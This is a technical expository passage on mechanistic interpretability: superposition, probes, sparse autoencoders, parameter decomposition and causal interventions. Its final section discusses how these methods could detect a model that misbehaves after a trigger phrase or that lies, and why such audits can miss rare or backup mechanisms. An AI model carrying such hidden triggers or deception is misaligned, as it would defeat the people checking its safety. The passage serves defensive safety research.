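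These failures could come from separate mechanisms for the two cases, or from a shared mechanism that something else interferes with. In the sentence "I am coming for tomorrow that way", replacing "I" with "you" makes "am" ungrammatical, so a model biased towards grammatical sentences will tend to change a word it was told to leave alone. Replacing an item in a list doesn't create this problem. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's correct answers are also inconclusive, because the model might have one general procedure for adding or just enough separate ones to cover the questions. A fractured representation could therefore persist without showing up in any ordinary test, so telling these possibilities apart requires evidence from inside the model.

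### How far training narrows the choice

Training does not select solutions at random. Gradient descent is unlikely to produce an elephant-shaped pattern in a hidden layer unless someone designs the loss to produce it. Weight decay penalises ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖², so training a linear network for long enough with sufficiently weak decay leads close to a minimum weight-norm solution, in which the similarities between hidden representations are fixed. Small initial weights have a similar effect. Braun and colleagues suggest that these pressures towards small weights might explain why separately trained networks, and perhaps brains, often have similar representations.

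*Representation biases* gives another reason to think practical constraints matter. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, so a system could compute the right answers while its internal values remain unreadable at every step. But such calculations are too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that limits on what a system can compute efficiently and learn easily may push real networks towards simpler, more similar representations.

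These constraints make the most arbitrary solutions unlikely, but ordinary training can still lead to different ones. Theiss and colleagues trained XOR networks with the same architecture and training procedure, and the 296 that succeeded fell into six types. Weight decay and dropout generally did not remove the bias towards easy features, which results from how training narrows the range of solutions. If every network represents the easy features most strongly, the networks will look alike even if they represent the hard ones differently.

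Training can also consistently lead to solutions that people would not call well organised. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to make gradient descent find organised solutions for three Picbreeder images: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They changed each nonzero weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the fraction of these weights for which it did.

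| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard ways of removing weights after training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removing units that duplicate others, with the best optimiser | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Evolved network | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The second method worked only near a particular number of layers, which differed between images. All the methods kept the same number of weights, so small size alone was not enough. The score comes from another model and gives little evidence of whether a network has separate controls for parts of the picture. Still, the results suggest that the usual pressure towards simple solutions does not reliably produce an organised one, and that changes to the wiring and optimiser can bring training closer to an organised solution.

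Behaviour is therefore still partly linked to representation. If we know the architecture, data, optimiser and regularisation, we can often predict some of the similarities that training will produce, and in a linear network with weight decay we can calculate all of them. But those similarities depend on the training procedure as well as the task. In the linear example with two inputs, penalising the hidden activations and output weights gave a cosine of 0, while penalising all the weights gave 0.5 for the same function.

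## Finding features and mechanisms in a trained network

Anyone who has a network's parameters can run it on any input, record every activation, change any number and run it again. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the network computes and uses, and for mechanisms, which are the parts of the network that compute features and turn them into outputs. They can't find these just by examining one unit at a time, because many units respond to several unrelated properties.

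### More features than units

One cause is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has units, as overlapping directions. A layer with two units has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can store three features in directions 120° apart:

f1 = (1, 0)
f2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
f3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5. The layer's representation of an input is the sum of the directions of its active features. To read a feature, the next layer takes the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction and applies a ReLU.

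| Active features | Representation | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the ReLU removes the false readings and the result is exact. When two are active, they halve each other's readings. When all three are active, they cancel out, so the input looks the same as one with no active features. Two or more features are active together in only 0.7 per cent of inputs if each is independently active in 5 per cent, but in 50 per cent of inputs if each is active half the time.

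*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) explains that overlap between two feature directions does more harm when their dot product is positive. If the directions are 60° apart, their dot product is 0.5. An input with only one of the features then gives a reading of 0.5 for the other, and the ReLU doesn't remove it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks store more extra features as the features become rarer. When all features were equally important and equally rare, their directions formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedrons. The paper warns that this geometry may be partly specific to the toy model.

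### How superposition distorts similarity scores

Two networks can store the same features and still get a low similarity score. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write a representation as h = Az, where z lists the strengths of the features and each column of A is the direction of one feature. The dot product of two representations is then

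h·h′ = zᵀ(AᵀA)z′

The matrix AᵀA contains the dot products between the feature directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and there are many inputs, linear CKA and the version of RSA that correlates similarities instead of their ranks both approach the cosine between the two networks' AᵀA matrices. Both scores therefore depend on how the features overlap in each network.

Suppose two networks store the same three features, one in directions 120° apart and the other in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The CKA between their representations is 0.84, below the maximum of 1, even though the features are the same.

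The effect grows with compression. If two networks of m units store the same n features in independent random directions, the expected score is about m/(m + n). For 1,000 features and 100 units, that is 0.09. If the networks share only some of their features, the shared fraction multiplies the score. Two 500-unit networks that share half of their 1,000 features would therefore score about 0.17, higher than the 100-unit pair, which shares all of its features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. But independent random directions are an extreme case, because networks with similar architectures and training may end up with related directions.

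A low score of this kind doesn't mean information is missing. If at most k of the n features are active at once, about k ln(n/k) units are enough to recover them under suitable conditions, up to a constant factor. For 10 active features out of 1,000, this comes to 46. When Liu and colleagues trained networks to recover the features, scores based on the recovered features stayed near 1 while scores based on the raw activations fell. Recovered features also scored higher than raw activations in pretrained image and language models.

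The shuffling correction described earlier removes similarity that arises by chance, but it can't restore similarity that superposition hides. Restoring that similarity requires recovering the features first, so the result depends on how well the recovery works.

### Probes

A probe is a simple model that predicts a property of the input from a network's representations. To build one, a researcher labels a set of inputs with the property, records their representations in one layer, fits a linear classifier to part of the set and measures its accuracy on the rest.

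The linear classifier that recovered the ten original CIFAR-10 classes from a network trained on merged classes was a probe. It read out information that the network had no output for.

A successful probe shows that someone can read a property from a layer, but not that the network uses it. In the "spread" network from the previous section, a probe can separate the two training inputs perfectly by the second hidden coordinate, but the output doesn't depend on that coordinate.

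A linear probe on a layer of 768 units can fit almost any labelling of 500 inputs, so its accuracy on the inputs used to fit it means little. A more powerful probe may compute the property itself. For example, a probe with two hidden ReLU units could predict XOR from the raw inputs, before the network has computed anything. If a probe does equally well when fitted to an untrained copy of the network, training did not create the information. If a linear probe fails, the layer may still store the property in a form that the probe can't read.

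### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, the researcher has to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead looks for features without labels. It is a small network trained on another network's representations, and it computes

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)
ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is a representation from the network under study, ĥ is the reconstruction, and z lists the strengths of the candidate features, usually many more than h has numbers. Each column of W_d is the direction of one candidate. A common loss is

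L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, favors explanations with few active features, and λ sets the balance between the two. The columns of W_d are fixed at length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest entries of z and doesn't use the penalty. Sparse autoencoders also have uses beyond the study of mechanisms. *BehaviorBox* (2025) describes a tool that applies one to word embeddings and model probabilities to find the kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

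The features that minimise the loss aren't always the ones a person would choose. Suppose that in the 120° example, feature 1 is "red" and feature 2 is "car". A red car has the representation (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder with the three original directions can reconstruct it with two active features, at a penalty of 2λ. With a fourth direction, (0.5, 0.87), it can use a single "red car" feature, at a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so the second has a lower loss. If red cars are common, the trained autoencoder may use one of its candidate features for them.

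Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the features an autoencoder learns depend on its random starting weights. They trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 33,000 candidate features, on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the features of one autoencoder with those of the other to maximize overall similarity, once using the weights into each feature and once using the weights out of it. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

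Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Across nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of each one's features appeared in none of the others.

Features found by several autoencoders were easier to explain on average, but some unmatched features also had a clear meaning. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that people would find meaningful.

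The overlap between the autoencoders' features rose with longer training and fell with more candidate features. It was higher for autoencoders trained with the L1 penalty than for TopK ones. Earlier studies of smaller L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the representations, but not a complete or unique list of what the network uses.

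Part of the disagreement may come from features that no single direction can capture. For example, a language model's representations of the months of the year form a circle, and an autoencoder can divide a circle into directions in many ways. Unexpected gaps in a general feature are another warning sign. A feature for words that start with L may fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead.

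### Decomposing the parameters

An autoencoder describes the representations that a layer produces, but not how the parameters produce them. Parameter decomposition splits the parameters themselves into components. The aims, as described in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), are that the components add up to the original parameters, that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input, and that each is simple.

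The usual building block is a matrix of the form uvᵀ, which reads an input x along the direction v and writes the result along the direction u, giving (v·x)u. Any weight matrix is a sum of such pieces, but the sum isn't unique. For example, the matrix that copies two inputs, x1 and x2, unchanged is the sum of one piece that copies x1 and another that copies x2. It is also the sum of a piece that reads and writes along (1, 1) and another that does so along (1, −1), with both directions scaled to length 1. If only one input is ever on at a time, the first sum uses one piece at a time and the second uses both, so the first is better when the aim is to use few pieces.

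Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a language model in this way. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of many pieces uvᵀ plus a small remainder.
2. Train a second network to estimate how important each piece is for each token of the text, from 0 to 1.
3. Shrink or remove the unimportant pieces in varying combinations, and penalise any resulting change in the model's output. Choose some combinations at random and others by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible.
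4. Penalise high importance, so that the model needs few pieces at a time, and add a further penalty for pieces that are important often.

The third step guards against false explanations. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a single test might class both as unused, but removing either one alone changes the output. A decomposition could also contain a separate piece for every training example, each built to reproduce the model's output for that example. It would fit perfectly without explaining how the model works. Testing many combinations of pieces rules out this decomposition, because the pieces made for other examples would interfere with the output.

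The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers decomposed all 24 of its weight matrices other than the embeddings, which gave about 10,000 pieces in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. When it ran with only those pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training compute. In an earlier study, replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction raised the loss to a level matching 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. The models are too different for a close comparison, but both methods leave a good deal of the model's performance unexplained.

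The damage test also reveals a weakness, because a longer search finds a much more harmful combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in output probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40 after 320. They don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible attack, since many tiny effects can add up, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

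The pieces also depend on the random start. When the researchers repeated the decomposition and matched each piece with its closest counterpart, the average cosine similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. They suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, appears to be the largest model researchers have tested the approach on. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposes only one of its weight matrices, but all 72 matrices of the much smaller GPT-2 small. The method links each piece of a matrix to a feature from a sparse autoencoder trained at the same time. It also trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

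To test whether the pieces had a recognisable meaning, they gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57 per cent for their method and 22 per cent for Bushnaq and colleagues'. They left out the training steps that make pieces removable in any combination, because these had mixed or negative effects on their measures. Their autoencoder is a variant of TopK, so its features may depend on the random start as well.

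### Changing a feature and watching the output

An activation and a property can be correlated for many reasons, including that both depend on something else. If a researcher changes only the activation and the output changes, the activation must affect the output. In the "spread" network, both hidden coordinates vary with the input, but adding 1 to the first raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to the second doesn't change it.

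Bushnaq and colleagues used this kind of test on a text in which their model had to close an angle bracket. The model gave the symbol ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one piece of a weight matrix lowered this to 0.158, removing another to 0.243, and removing both to 0.046. The probability shifted to other closing symbols, so the two pieces seem to help the model choose the right kind of bracket rather than predict that a bracket is due.

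Cao and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should end with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced the model's ability to complete such sentences to a group of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Removing two pieces from the weights of one of these heads largely suppressed the attention pattern that the head contributes to the task. Cao and colleagues treat this result as causal evidence and their probes only as supporting evidence.

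An intervention can still miss a mechanism if the network has a backup. Consider the output

y = h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1)

When h1 and h2 are both 1, y is 1. Setting only one of them to 0 leaves y at 1, so neither seems to matter, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0.

The result also depends on the value that replaces the original activation. For the input (1, 1), network A has the hidden values 2 and 1 and returns 0. If we set the second value to zero, the output rises to 2. If we set it to 0.25, its average over the four XOR inputs, the output rises only to 1.5. No input to network A can produce the hidden values (2, 0) or (2, 0.25), so both tests put the network into a state that never occurs in use. Removing part of a weight matrix avoids choosing a replacement value, but it can also produce activations that the original network would never compute.

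Even a clean intervention shows only that one thing affects another on the inputs tested, without giving the rule that connects them. Bushnaq and colleagues drew diagrams of how strongly a model's pieces influence one another, but point out that nobody could compute the model's output from such a diagram alone.

A stricter test is to predict the effect of a change in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that was active at the start of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its write direction to make the model complete them with the letter "o". The edit worked, but it had side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had also deliberately picked an easy case. The edit is good evidence that they understood what this piece does, but it isn't evidence that they understood the thousands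 of others.

### When two explanations are the same

Two explanations of a network can describe the same procedure in different words. Two networks can also give the same answers by different procedures, as networks A and B do on the four XOR questions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a definition that covers both cases, in which two explanations are equivalent if they describe exactly the same networks.

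Nobody can check every such network, so the test uses samples to estimate whether two networks work in the same way. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that play no role in the behaviour under study. It then checks whether a variant's hidden representations are closer to those of another variant of the same network or to those of a variant of the other network. Closeness is measured by how well a linear transformation can turn one set of representations into the other. If the two networks work in the same way, the variant from the same network should be closer about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If it is always closer, the score is 0.

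Sun and Toneva first tried this on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Networks with the same procedure scored high when compared with each other. Scores between different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and scores between sorting and counting procedures averaged 0.01. The test could therefore distinguish networks with similar accuracy, and it could also detect partial similarity between procedures.

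They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the sentences about John and Mary. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models of different sizes. If such results are reliable, a researcher could study a mechanism in a model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

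To run the test, researchers must know which parts of a network they can safely alter, so they have to locate the mechanism first, even if they can't yet explain it. The test also relies on representational similarity, which superposition and dominant easy features can distort. A high score applies only to the behaviour tested, so two models could handle these sentences in the same way and differ in everything else.

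### Reverse engineering and learning mechanics

The methods described so far belong to an effort to reverse-engineer trained networks by breaking them into parts and explaining what each part does. Some researchers hope to combine these explanations into a full account of a model, while others want only enough understanding to fix particular problems.

Simon and colleagues argue for a different kind of understanding, which they call learning mechanics. They think networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because their workings are hidden, so they want mathematical laws for aggregate quantities, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. The solvable linear networks and infinite-width limits described earlier are part of this programme.

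The practical successes of neural network theory so far concern training. In a transformer set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. Theory led to another way of scaling the network that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. In experiments, a model's loss also falls as a power of its size, its data and its training compute, but no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents.

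Sceptics object that the systems theorists can solve are primitive compared with a language model. Simon and colleagues agree that a full theory of language models is a long way off, but reply that partial theories, such as the one for learning rates, are already useful. They also compare learning mechanics to physics, reverse engineering networks to biology, and studying a model's abilities and goals to psychology.

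Reverse engineering trained networks and developing a theory of training could help each other. Simon and colleagues describe reverse engineering as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Researchers usually assume that features are directions, that mechanisms sit in particular parts of the network, that each mechanism is active on few inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could establish when these assumptions hold. Researchers still have no agreed mathematical definition of a feature.

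Reverse engineering can help people who judge a model's safety investigate a specific suspicion. For example, if a model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase, a researcher who found the mechanism responsible could work out what activates it, then remove it to check whether the misbehavior stops. Even then, the network might have a backup mechanism that can produce the same behavior.

Showing that no dangerous mechanism exists is much harder. Some researchers have hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to verify, for instance, that the model never lies. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with different random starts give different lists, which weakens that hope. A feature's absence from one list is poor evidence that the model lacks it. A rare mechanism could also fall in the part of the performance that a decomposition fails to reproduce.

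Learning mechanics could help with other questions, such as how a change in training would probably affect a model, or whether a finding from a small model should hold for a larger one. Simon and colleagues also argue that regulators need a clear description of the technology, which a theory could provide. But rare behaviour has little effect on averages. If a model misbehaves in one answer in a million, and its loss on those answers is higher by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself, and whether an answer is deceptive is one of those questions.
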